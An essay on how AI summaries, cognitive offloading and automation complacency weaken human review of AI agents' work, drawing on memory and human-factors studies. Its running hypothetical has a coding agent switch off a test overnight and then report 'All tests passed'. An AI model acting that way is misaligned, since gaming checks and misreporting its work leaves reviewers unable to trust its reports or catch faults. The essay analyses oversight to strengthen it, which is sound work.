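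In *Would Socrates Have Valued AI?*, published in Daily Philosophy, Daniel Gauss argues that AI does what Socrates faulted writing for failing to do: it responds to objections, revises what it has said and adapts to the person asking. He anticipates the objection that AI has no wisdom and only imitates understanding, and answers that Socrates also denied being wise and that his questions helped other people reach their own insights. Elay Shech argues similarly in an essay for the John Templeton Foundation that people can question a language model, ask for its reasons and demand sources, which is much more like a Platonic dialogue than static writing is. However, Shech does not think it can replace live conversation in a classroom.

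Stolz, Winterburn and Palmer (2024), in *Is learning with ChatGPT really learning?*, disagree. They conclude that GPT-3 and similar models cannot meet the standard set by Plato's theory of knowledge. They also cite the models' factual unreliability, an argument that has weakened as models have improved. Their main point does not depend on error rates, because in the *Phaedrus* the person who defends a claim must know the truth about the subject, and a system could give correct answers without knowing it.

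A defence also needs someone to take responsibility for it. In Daily Philosophy's *The Chatbot*, a dialogue between Socrates and ChatGPT, Socrates gets the chatbot to concede that it cannot be held responsible for anything it says. This is not strong evidence, because a chatbot will concede many things under pressure, but the point is sound. A colleague who vouches for a piece of code may have to answer for it later, so they have a reason to check it first.

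Gauss's argument works best for learning. A student who wants to understand courage can make progress with a partner who knows nothing about it, as long as the partner asks good questions, because the student works out the answer. But the reviewer of the payment software wants to know whether the agent switched off a test overnight. Nobody can work that out by examining their own assumptions, because the evidence is in the log.

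Questioning the summariser can still help. If the reviewer asks, "Did the agent switch off any tests?", and the summariser searches the full log, it may well find the entry. But the reviewer first has to think of the question, which requires knowing how such work goes wrong. Follow-up questions may also expose a contradiction between two answers, which a reviewer can notice without having read the log.

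But the summariser may only repeat its error. If it is working from a shortened copy of the log that lacks the entry, every answer will lack it too. If it read the entry and classed it as routine housekeeping, it may do so again when the reviewer asks whether anything important is missing. Unlike a scroll, a chatbot can restate the mistake in new words, which the reviewer may take for a second piece of evidence. Asking how sure it is may not help much either. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that language models tended to rate their confidence between 80 and 100% whether or not they were right, although newer models' ratings may be more accurate.

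The conversation can also affect the reviewer. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* suggests that when a system gives advice in socially responsive language, users may respond to its perceived status as well as to what it says. A courteous, patient reply could therefore make the reviewer more confident without adding evidence. It is safer for the reviewer to ask where the test results are in the log and then read those lines.

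## Do people remember less of what they store outside their heads?

The Vai studies compared people who could write with people who could not. Over the past fifteen years, psychologists have tested Thamus' prediction more directly. They let people store some material outside their heads, then take it away and test how much they remember.

### Forty-eight words and a missing list

*Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading* (Magen and Tomer-Offen, 2025) gives a clear example of the method. In each of two experiments, 40 students typed lists of words into a document as the words appeared on a screen. They could consult the document during the tests on the first two lists, so they got almost everything right and had good reason to trust it. They also typed the third list, which had 48 words, but could not consult the document during that test. The experimenters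 had warned half of the students beforehand, while the other half expected to have their document as usual.

The students who trusted the document recalled fewer words, by more than two standard deviations, which is a very large gap for a psychology experiment. They also did worse when shown words and asked which had been on the list. In the first experiment they recognised 68% of the listed words, against 85% for the students with a warning, and wrongly accepted 20% of the unlisted words, against 11%. The second experiment gave almost the same figures. Accepting a false item is a serious mistake for anyone who has to check a record, such as the merchant whose clerk enters a wrong figure in the ledger.

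Both groups saw and typed the same words for the same length of time, so they must have processed them differently. Magen and Tomer-Offen propose that remembering takes effort, and that people don't make the effort when they can rely on the document instead. Similarly, when experimenters tell people that they can forget certain words, people remember those words worse than the rest, probably because they stop trying to memorize them.

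The evidence is less clear on whether people who offload the details still remember the outline. The 48 words belonged to eight categories, and the students who trusted the document remembered fewer categories as well as fewer words. Two earlier studies had found that people still remembered the theme of a list after offloading it, but those lists had only 10 to 15 words on a single theme. If complexity explains the difference, someone who stores a long and varied record may forget its outline as well as its details.

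### Deciding what to write down

A 2016 review by Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert set out a framework for research on offloading. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary of the review, offloading improves performance on the task at hand but reduces unaided memory and skill for the same material. People often decide when to offload based on beliefs about their own minds, and these beliefs are often wrong. They may write down a phone number they would have remembered, or go to the shop without a list they needed.

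The psychologist Benjamin Storm reports on his research page that using the internet to find one piece of information can affect how much people rely on it to find others. People may therefore come to depend on an external store of information without ever judging that they need it.

### The "Google effect" and its replications

The best-known experiments on offloading appeared in *Science* in 2011. Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner had people type 40 trivia statements into a computer and led them to believe that it would either save or erase them. According to Flusberg and Ramos (2018), in *Saving-enhanced memory in the real world*, people who thought the computer had erased the statements remembered more of them, whether or not they had been asked to remember them. Sparrow and colleagues also found that people who expected to have access later were better at remembering where to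 find the information. Journalists and researchers called these findings the "Google effect", but *The Psychologist* pointed out at the time that the recall experiment did not involve the internet and that notebooks might have given similar results.

Most of the doubts about the paper concern a different experiment, which tested whether hard questions make people think of the internet. Undergraduates answered 16 easy or 16 hard questions, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons, and then named the colour of words on a screen while holding a six-digit number in mind. A word already on someone's mind tends to distract them from its colour. After hard questions, the students were slower to name the colour of words like "Google" than of ordinary words.

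In 2018 an international team published its attempts to repeat 21 social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. McGill University's *digital amnesia has been exaggerated* reports that the team found a similar result for 62% of them, with effects on average half the original size. The team did not find a similar result for the colour-naming experiment. Sparrow objected that the team had shown each word more than once, changed the six-digit number only between blocks of words, and used outdated computer terms. Her original experiment dated from 2006, and its word list included the search engines Altavista and Lycos. The team had asked her for materials beforehand but received none.

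Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, repeated the experiment in German with these objections in mind. He showed each word once, gave a new number before every word and chose current terms such as "WhatsApp". After hard questions, the 89 people in his analysis took 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 milliseconds to respond to ordinary words, so the internet words did not slow them down. His data were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. There are good grounds for dropping this finding, because two replications have failed and the second met most of Sparrow's objections.

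The 2018 project did not test Sparrow's finding about saved and erased statements, so its results are not grounds for dropping that finding. Margondai and colleagues nonetheless cite the project as a reason to set aside Sparrow's result on recall. However, KQED, a public broadcaster in California, reports that many researchers could not find better memory for deleted information than for saved information. In 2021, researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, recovered the effect by adding a practice round in which participants could see that the computer saved their work. When the practice round showed that saving was unreliable, the effect did not appear. People apparently need a reason to trust that information has been stored before they stop trying to remember it, which is also why Magen and Tomer-Offen began with two lists that students could read back.

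Combining the studies does not settle the question, because they measured such different things that their average gives little information about recall. Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles and found a moderate effect overall. The comparisons included measures of behaviour, brain activity and people's confidence in their own minds, and the effects ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations.

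### Saving one file helps people learn the next

People who stop working on what they have saved may be able to put more effort into something else. Stone and Storm tested this in three experiments, reported in *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning* (*Psychological Science*, 2015). In the first, 20 students studied two ten-word files in each of six rounds. After studying the first file, they either saved it, knowing they could look at it again before its test, or closed it without saving. They then studied the second file, counted backwards in threes for 20 seconds and recalled what they could. They remembered 43% of the second file if they had saved the first one, and 33% if they had not.

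The benefit depended on whether saving worked. In the second experiment, Stone and Storm told all 48 students that the computer sometimes failed to save files. For half of the students, the saved files always opened, and these students again remembered more of the second file when they had saved (39%) than when they had not (30%). The other students got an error message every time they tried to open a saved file, and they remembered 35% whether they had saved or not. Since both groups had heard the same warning, the difference came from their experience with the saved files. A notice that an AI system can make mistakes may likewise have little effect on a reviewer whose summaries have all been accurate so far.

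In the third experiment, Stone and Storm varied the length of the first list. When it had eight words, students remembered 44% of the second list if they had saved the first and 30% if they had not. When it had two words, they remembered just under half of the second list either way. Students who saved eight words therefore learned new ones almost as well as they did when the first list had only two.

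Flusberg and Ramos found the same benefit with printed lists, which 50 students either filed in a folder or shredded before studying the next list. The students remembered 3.9 words of the next list after filing and 3.3 after shredding, so the effect does not require a computer. *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) replicated the benefit in three experiments, and in one of them people also remembered fewer of the words they had saved. Fellers and Storm (2024) found it when people saved only part of a list and kept the rest in their heads.

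Thamus's argument rests partly on an unstated premise that people do not put the effort they save into something better. These results count against it, since people in the laboratory put saved effort to better use within a minute. They gain only about one word in a list of ten, and the gain comes from setting aside material they have already studied. A reviewer who takes notes on one log before moving on to the next might benefit in the same way, but the results may not apply to a reviewer who reads only summaries and has never studied the logs.

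### Faster work and weaker memory

*Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) measured the gain and the loss from offloading in the same people. Participants copied arrangements of pictures from one window on a tablet to another, with only one window open at a time. They could memorise several pictures before switching windows, or switch often and rely on the screen instead.

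In the first of three experiments, each with 172 students, half of the participants had to wait two seconds whenever they opened the window with the original arrangement. The delay made them rely more on their own memory, and they opened the window 2.3 times per arrangement, against 3.6 times for participants without the delay. It also made them slower, at 55 seconds per arrangement against 49, not counting the waiting time. But they remembered more as a result, and in a surprise test afterwards they put 7.1 of the 12 pictures back in the right place, against 5.9 for the other participants.

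People who know that a test is coming can try to protect their memory. In the second experiment, which used eight pictures, the researchers told half of the students about the test. Those students looked at the original less often, worked more slowly and remembered about one more picture per arrangement. In the third experiment, where the window opened without a delay for everyone, the researchers made half of the students copy one picture at a time, so that they had to offload as much as possible.

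| How students copied | Did they know about the test? | Seconds per arrangement | Pictures in the right place, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many pictures at a time as they liked | No | 42.6 | 4.7 |
| As many pictures at a time as they liked | Yes | 45.4 | 5.2 |
| One picture at a time | No | 35.4 | 1.8 |
| One picture at a time | Yes | 45.4 | 4.2 |

Among the students who had to copy one picture at a time, knowing about the test more than doubled the number they put back correctly. They nearly caught up with the students who could copy freely, although they were still worse at picking out which pictures had been in the arrangement. So heavy offloading does not have to ruin memory if people still try to learn the material. Doing so seems to take extra time. Students who knew about the test were slower overall, by ten seconds per arrangement in the one-at-a-time groups. For students who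 could copy freely, knowing about the test made no clear difference to how often they looked or how much they remembered. Because this conflicts with the second experiment, Grinschgl and colleagues draw no strong conclusion about whether announcing a test changes how much people offload.

Attention also mattered in Linda Henkel's study of photography, which Flusberg and Ramos describe. Visitors on a museum tour remembered less about objects they photographed than about objects they only looked at. This difference disappeared when Henkel told them to zoom in on part of the object before photographing it. Those visitors still stored an image, but they had to look closely at the object first.

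### Search and the appearance of wisdom

Thamus also predicted that readers would seem wise without being so, which is about what people believe they know. In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported that searching the internet raised people's estimates of their own knowledge. Later experiments by Adrian Ward suggest the same. PsyPost's *people attribute information they found online to their own memory* describes one in which participants answered ten general knowledge questions, either on their own or with Google, and then rated their mental abilities. The people with Google got more answers right and were also more confident in their own memory.

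In Ward's second experiment, people who had used Google on one test expected to do better on the next, even without it. According to Technology Networks' *"Just Google It" Could Have Impacts on Our Memory Muscles*, he told participants that they would take another test without any outside sources and asked them to predict their scores. Those who had used Google the first time expected to do significantly better than those who had not. Clark and Chalmers argue that a notebook can hold part of someone's memory, and perhaps a search engine can too, in which case people who feel more knowledgeable with Google at hand are not mistaken. But it is difficult to defend Ward's participants this way, because they were predicting what they could do without the search engine.

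The size of the illusion is harder to judge. People who answer hard questions unaided find out how much they don't know, which may lower their confidence. A gap between the two groups could therefore come partly from Google users overestimating their own knowledge and partly from the others becoming less confident. Either way, people who look things up don't find out how much they don't know. This could matter a good deal to a reviewer, who has to judge whether they understand an agent's work well enough to approve it without opening the log.

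This evidence fits Thamus' complaint about false wisdom better than the recall experiments fit his prediction about memory. Within a single session, people became overconfident in their memory in general, whereas the recall experiments found that they remembered particular words and pictures less well.

### Forgetting a list and losing the ability to learn one

Thamus said that writing would make people forgetful. If he was right, people who rely on written notes would become worse at remembering things they never wrote down. An experimenter could test this by asking people who have relied on notes for a long time to learn new material without them.

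Grinschgl and colleagues did something like this on a very small scale. Between the copying task and the memory test, their participants took two tests of short-term memory, one with patterns of coloured squares and one with sequences of locations. In the first experiment, people who had offloaded more did about as well as people who had offloaded less (3.8 squares against 3.9, and 4.8 locations against 4.7). In the later experiments, students who did not know about the coming test did slightly worse on the sequences, but their scores were not clearly related to how much they had offloaded. The copying took twenty minutes at most, which is probably too short to weaken anyone's memory, so these results do not rule out a slow decline over years.

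Most of the recall experiments fit the explanation that people remember less because they don't try, which gives little support to a general decline in memory. If so, people can remember more by trying, as the students did when they knew they would lose their list. In the saving experiments, people even remembered new material better straight after offloading. Someone who never tries might eventually get worse at remembering from lack of practice, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

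Studies that follow people for longer give mixed results. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which habitual use of satellite navigation predicted worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. They also cite a 2025 analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. Neither finding establishes a cause. People with a poor sense of direction may use navigation more, and people whose memory is failing may stop using computers. If navigation devices do cause the decline, the loss is in the ability that the device takes over, and it is about as narrow as the gains that Scribner and Cole found among the Vai.

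## What do people know after reading an AI summary?

The students in the offloading experiments had all seen the material before they lost access to it. A reviewer who reads only an AI summary has never seen the log, so they can know only what the summary contains about the run. A reviewer who reads the log first knows more, but the summary may then change what they remember of the log.

### What summaries leave out

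Summaries have to leave things out, so mentioning only a few actions is weak evidence that a summary is bad. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that an agent's closing message referred to about one action in eleven, but the reader lost nothing if the other ten were routine. It matters more whether a summary keeps the important parts, and AI summaries of whole books often didn't, according to FABLES, a 2024 study described in *The summary that ate the caveat*. Between a third and two thirds of the summaries omitted key events, and up to nearly 40% dropped significant details. Models have improved since then, so omission rates are probably lower now, but a book is a fair comparison for a log of several hundred pages.

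An omission can also change the meaning of what remains. Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowered blood pressure in men over sixty. A summary that reads "the drug lowers blood pressure" leaves out who was studied, and so makes a much broader claim than the trial did. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, checked 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models for this fault. Most of the models made broader claims than the original texts, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Three models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B) did so in 26 to 73% of cases.

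Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries with human ones and found that the models' odds of overgeneralising were 4.85 times those of human writers. This doesn't quite mean that the models overgeneralised five times as often, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If human writers overgeneralised in 10% of their summaries (an invented figure), their odds would be 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The models' odds would then be about 0.54, which corresponds to 35% of summaries, or three and a half times as many. That is still a large difference, though all of these models are now more than a year and a half old.

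The agent's statement "All tests passed" in the payment example is too broad in the same way. If the agent had written "All the tests that ran passed", a careful reviewer might have asked which tests did not run.

Summaries can also shift the tone of a text. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes research at the University of California, San Diego, in which 84% of people would buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews, against 52% after reading the original reviews. The summaries changed the framing of the reviews and relied more on text near the beginning. If summaries of agents' logs do the same, they are more likely to omit that an agent switched off a test late in its run than to omit the plan it wrote at the start.

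### Twenty summaries of a car crash

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno study how often AI summaries are wrong and how a wrong summary affects someone who saw the original event. They use two animated clips from earlier memory research. In each 25-second clip, as SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes it, a red car comes up to a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian, who gets up and walks over to the driver. One clip has a stop sign at the junction and the other has a yield sign (the American "give way"), but they are otherwise almost the same.

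The researchers had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarize each clip five times, for a total of 20 summaries. They asked for factual, neutral accounts of at least 300 words, without speculation. Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details, and each contained between 7 and 21 mistakes. Thirteen had inaccuracies the researchers classed as critical, twelve added things that were not in the clip, such as extra vehicles, and in one the pedestrian never entered the road.

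These numbers are startling, but they come from one prompt and two versions of the same scene. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a lightweight model from 2025, and stronger models may do much better. The 300-word minimum may explain some of the additions, since that is a lot for a 25-second clip. It can't explain why the collision was left out, since describing it would have helped reach the minimum.

It is harder to tell whether the models failed to detect the collision or detected it and left it out. A model that misreads video may still read an agent's text log accurately, so the 19 out of 20 figure is poor evidence of how often an agent would leave a disabled test out of its summary.

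### A correct memory and a wrong summary

The second part of the work studies people, and the quality of current models matters less here. Participants watched one of the two clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it and took a test of 12 questions, each with two possible answers. Reports of the experiment give its size as either 331 or 328 because 331 people finished both sessions and 328 remained after attention checks.

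For this part, the researchers introduced errors deliberately instead of using the models' own mistakes. In AI-written summaries, they replaced the sentences about details that differ between the clips with text from other AI outputs, so people who had seen a stop sign read about a yield sign, and vice versa. Among those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% remembered the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. People still remembered the scene in general, since 96.6% correctly answered whether it took place by day or by night. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that it also made no difference whether people believed an AI or a human had written the summary.

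The test offered only two answers, so the 55% of the misled group who got the sign wrong all chose the one in the summary over the one they had been shown. Some of them may have missed the sign and taken their answer from the summary, so this doesn't prove that the summary erased a memory. The accurate summaries will likewise have given the right answer to people who had missed or forgotten the sign. Working out how much of the 39-point gap came from misleading people and how much came from helping them would require a group that read nothing about the sign.

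The experiment updates a famous 1978 study in which Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed people slides of a car hitting a pedestrian and then gave some of them misleading information, such as the wrong road sign. The false information misled people more when they received it just before the test than when they received it right after the slides, according to SmarterArticles. Sim and colleagues' participants read the summary and took the test in the same session, so they saw the error when it was most likely to mislead them. A reviewer who reads a log in the evening and the summary the next morning, before a noon deadline, would be in much the same position.

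SmarterArticles calls the planted errors an important caveat, but argues that they weaken the result less than they seem to, because the first part of the work showed that such errors are routine. That is only partly right, because the most striking fault in the 20 summaries was an omission, and the experiment tested a contradiction. Someone who reads an account that leaves out the collision may well still remember it.

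Other experiments have found similar effects with written material, which is closer to a log. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes one in which 180 people read an article on elections, drug development or shoplifting and then did a short unrelated task. Some then read an AI summary of the article and others discussed it with an AI. In half of these groups, the AI mixed false details with the facts. Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* reports that people who got the misleading summaries or chats also retained less of the true information and were less confident about what they did retain. *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that errors in an AI-written police report can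 distort memory of the incident, and that safeguards only partly prevent this.

A drop in confidence might prompt someone to go back to the source, but confidence doesn't always drop. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) instructed an AI to give definite, false answers about videos, and people's confidence was the same in all three conditions of the study.

Socrates conceded that writing can remind people of what they already know. But in the crash experiment, most people given a wrong reminder answered wrongly, even though they had seen the sign themselves. Reminders are most useful when memory has faded, which is also when readers are least able to notice that a reminder is wrong.

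### When AI summaries improve recall

An accurate summary may teach people more than an ordinary human text. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with history that few Americans know well. In the first study, 193 people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, either in a blog post by experts at the University of Washington or in an overview of about 500 words by GPT-4o. In the second study, about 1,900 people read about the strike and student protests that began in 1968, either on Wikipedia or in an AI version of similar length. Everyone answered factual questions immediately after reading.

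Readers of the AI text did better in both studies, by 0.48 standard deviations, which means the average one outscores roughly two thirds of the people who read the human text. Telling people that an AI had written the text did not reduce the benefit, and it held across levels of income, education and digital literacy. Karell and colleagues can't be sure of the cause, but the AI texts had shorter sentences than the Wikipedia articles and scored as more readable.

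The researchers concede that the first study may be a best case for AI, because they gave GPT-4o the test questions and answers and told it to cover them. The second study was fairer, because readers could answer its questions from any of the texts. That design cleanly compares how well people take in what they read, but it also means that omissions could not lower a summary's score.

In the second study, Karell and colleagues also included AI texts they had deliberately slanted to the left or right. Readers of these texts, too, scored higher than the Wikipedia readers on the factual questions. So a manager who quizzed reviewers on the facts in a summary would learn little about whether it had given them a slanted picture.

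### When they leave people with less to say

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun's seven experiments, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, suggest the opposite. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of them. In one, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They researched the subject with either Google or ChatGPT and then wrote the advice. Those who used ChatGPT spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They also put less thought into the advice and felt it was less their own.

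People who had searched the web also wrote longer advice with more original content, and their texts resembled one another less. In another experiment, people gave advice on a healthier lifestyle after using either ordinary Google results or Google's AI Overview, so the brand of the tool could not explain the difference. Other participants then rated the advice, and across the experiments they were less likely to adopt advice based on AI summaries.

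Melumad and Yun controlled for the possibility that web searchers simply found more information. In an experiment with 1,979 people, each person could type only one query, and everyone got the same results whatever they typed, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The researchers attribute the summary readers' shallower knowledge to effort, since a summary spares people the work of finding sources and putting them together. Magen and Tomer-Offen found something similar with word lists, where people who trusted their document apparently did not try to remember the words.

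Participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so they had little reason to do more than the tool required. A reviewer whose name goes on the approval has more at stake and might read a summary more critically.

### Why the results differ

Karell and colleagues gave each participant one finished text and asked about facts in it, while Melumad and Yun had people gather material and then produce something of their own. AI summaries may well help with one task and harm the other, just as a student can learn a textbook's chapter summary perfectly and still be unable to write an essay on the subject.

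A simple formula shows how much depends on the choice of questions:

P(reader knows a fact in the source) = P(summary includes it) × P(reader retains it, once included)

Suppose people retain 50% of the facts in an original text and 70% of the facts in a clear summary (the figures are again invented). If a test covers only facts that appear in both texts, readers of the summary score 70% and readers of the original score 50%. But if the summary contains 30% of the original's facts and the test covers every fact in the original, readers of the summary score 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%, while readers of the original still score 50%.

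A long log can reverse the result again. Nobody retains half of a log of several hundred pages, and a tired reviewer might retain 5%, so by this measure the summary would be better, at 21%. But the formula treats all facts as equally important, and a reviewer who knows a fifth of the facts about the payment software may still not know the one that should stop the release.

The formula can't explain Melumad and Yun's result when both groups got the same material, so effort must explain it. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* cites another experiment that supports them on effort. People who researched a topic with ChatGPT reported less mental load than those who used a search engine, while the search users seemed to engage with the topic in more depth. The paper also cites a study of undergraduates that fits less well with a division between facts and depth. Students who used ChatGPT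 reported being more engaged but scored lower on a test that included multiple-choice questions than students who studied in the traditional way. So AI help does not always improve scores on factual tests, even if Karell and colleagues' short texts did, and people may misjudge how well they are learning.

A reviewer needs both kinds of knowledge. To approve the payment code, they need a few facts, such as whether every test ran. They also have to decide what facts to ask for, which is more like writing advice for a friend, because nobody gives them the questions.

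### Remembering which ideas came from AI

People can also remember a claim correctly and forget where they got it. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) had 184 people come up with five short ideas for solving each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and later write a sentence explaining each idea. They did half of each task alone. For the other half, they used a chatbot and had to copy its text. About a week later they saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with the chatbot's help.

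| Who supplied the idea? | Who wrote the sentence? | How often people named the source of the idea correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% |

(The percentages are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.)

When the AI had supplied an idea and participants had explained it in their own words, they later mistook the idea for their own about six times in ten, so they did worse than if they had guessed, which would be right half of the time. Psychologists who study this kind of memory think that people work out where a thought came from by the traces it left, such as the effort of producing it. Participants may have mistaken the effort of writing the explanation for the effort of having the idea. AI text is also easy to read, and people can mistake ease of reading for a sign that they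 produced something themselves.

Most participants did not realise how often they were wrong. They overestimated their accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. They also claimed to remember working on about a quarter of the sentences they had never seen, and nearly 40% of those that dealt with a problem they had worked on.

These people were inventing solutions, not checking someone else's work, so reviewers may not make the same mistakes. But reviewers often have to explain a decision in their own words, and if they take the reason from a summary, they are expressing an AI's idea in a sentence of their own.

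### Two reviewers and one log

Suppose Ines and Tom are reviewing the payment software. Ines read the whole log last night, but Tom hasn't opened it. This morning, they both read the agent's one-page summary, which includes the sentence "All tests passed."

Tom may come away knowing the page very well. If Karell and colleagues' results carry over, he could answer questions about it better than about a page of the same length by a human colleague, and he would correctly report that, according to the agent, all tests passed. But he has never seen the entry about the switched-off test, so he knows nothing that would contradict the summary. Melumad and Yun's results suggest that he may also have fewer questions of his own, because he didn't piece the night's events together himself. He might have checked the log if he had wondered about skipped tests.

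If Ines remembers the entry, she will see that "All tests passed" is misleading, and she knows roughly where in the log to look for proof. But the summary may replace what she remembers, as misleading information seems to have done for many people in the crash experiment. She is probably safer than they were, because a road sign is a small detail to someone watching a car hit a pedestrian, while a switched-off test is what a reviewer is looking for. But if she took the entry for routine housekeeping the night before, it was as minor to her as the sign was to them, and she may accept the agent's version without noticing any conflict.

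A week later, a manager asks both of them how they knew the tests had passed. If Tom wrote "tests all fine, safe to release" in his approval, he put the agent's claim in his own words. Zindulka and colleagues' participants were worst at tracing the source of AI ideas that they had reworded, and Tom may sincerely remember having checked. The mistake is even easier for Ines, who did read the log. She remembers spending an evening on test results and could easily believe that she found the claim there.

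## Do reviewers miss more errors when an AI helps them?

Tom approved the payment code without opening the log. Research on automation suggests that even conscientious people stop checking a system once it has behaved the same way for long enough, though Tom may simply have been careless. This research began in aviation, long before AI could write summaries.

### Watching gauges in a simulated cockpit

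In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simple simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the gauges for malfunctions. Participants had to spot any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, and alternated between a low share and a high one every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were detecting substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than those with the alternating routine.

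*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on an early version of the experiment, with 24 people. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, in which the pointer on one of four gauges moved off centre. If the routine caught the malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault. If it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The routine caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions at its high setting and 9 at its low one.

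The experimenters had told everyone that the routine was not completely reliable, but people with the constant routine kept missing many of its failures. People with the variable routine caught more than 80% of failures after the fourth block. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the routine off. The constant-routine group then improved but never caught up with the other group. Like the sentence "All tests passed" in the agent's summary, the green light signals success while something is wrong.

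To explain the difference, Parasuraman and his co-workers drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and keep that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. On this account, a routine that keeps changing stops people from settling on a view. An explanation less critical of the participants is that they sensibly put their attention where it is needed. Someone whose routine catches 14 malfunctions out of 16 has only two to find in ten minutes, and has two other jobs to do. But in that case people whose routine was consistently poor, who had seven to find, should have watched more closely, and they did about as badly as those whose routine was consistently good. The groups were very small, though, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference between them.

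The effect does seem to depend on people having other work to do. In the 1993 experiments, people whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research that followed in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found that both complacency and automation bias affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. An organisation therefore can't assume that experience or a warning about automation bias will protect its reviewers.

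A reviewer with one log to read and no other tasks may miss fewer errors than these findings suggest, but few reviewers work like that. Gauges are also much easier to judge than logs, because anyone who looks at the pointer can see that it has moved. These experiments therefore test whether people examine the evidence, and provide little evidence about whether they would understand it.

### Three suggested answers

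The cockpit experiments compared one kind of automation with another, whereas Shi and colleagues compared their unaided committees of three with people who had AI help. The 3,957 questions came from eight datasets and asked, for example, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, or whether an agent had behaved suspiciously during a long task. Each question went to three people without help, three with one kind of help and three with another. In total, 416 people recruited through the site Prolific made 35,613 judgements. The most common answer in each group of three was treated as the group's answer.

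In the first kind of help, Sonnet suggested up to three answers, each with a short reason, and the person chose one or wrote another. Shi and colleagues shuffled the suggestions and hid the model's confidence because they hoped seeing alternatives would help people notice when the model's top answer was wrong. In the second, Gemini divided the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the others to the person.

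With suggested answers, overall accuracy barely changed, but the catch rate fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

| | When Sonnet was right (65.3% of questions) | When Sonnet was wrong (34.7%) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without help | 76.2% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| People with suggested answers | 83.5% | 20.6% | 61.7% |

Each total is an average of the two figures before it, weighted by how often Sonnet was right or wrong:

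Without help: 0.653 × 0.762 + 0.347 × 0.367 = 0.4976 + 0.1273 = 0.6249, or 62.5%

With help: 0.653 × 0.835 + 0.347 × 0.206 = 0.5453 + 0.0715 = 0.6168, or 61.7%

The second product in each line is the share of all questions on which people were right and Sonnet was wrong. These useful corrections fell from 12.7% without help to about 7.1% with it, a loss of 5.6 percentage points. But people with help also agreed more often with Sonnet's correct answers, which added 4.8 points to their total, so the two changes nearly cancelled out.

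This isn't obviously a bad trade. People rejected a correct answer from Sonnet on 15.5% of all questions without help and 10.8% with it. False alarms waste time, and colleagues may stop listening to a reviewer who raises too many. But an organisation that already has Sonnet's answer gains only when a reviewer corrects a wrong one, and the suggestions reduced those corrections by more than two fifths.

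Better models would make the loss harder to see. If the four percentages in the middle of the table stayed the same while the AI improved, help would raise overall accuracy whenever the AI was right on more than about 69% of questions. If the AI was right on 95%, people would score 74.2% without help and 80.4% with it. Yet of the AI's 50 errors in 1,000 answers, people would catch about 18 without help and 10 with it.

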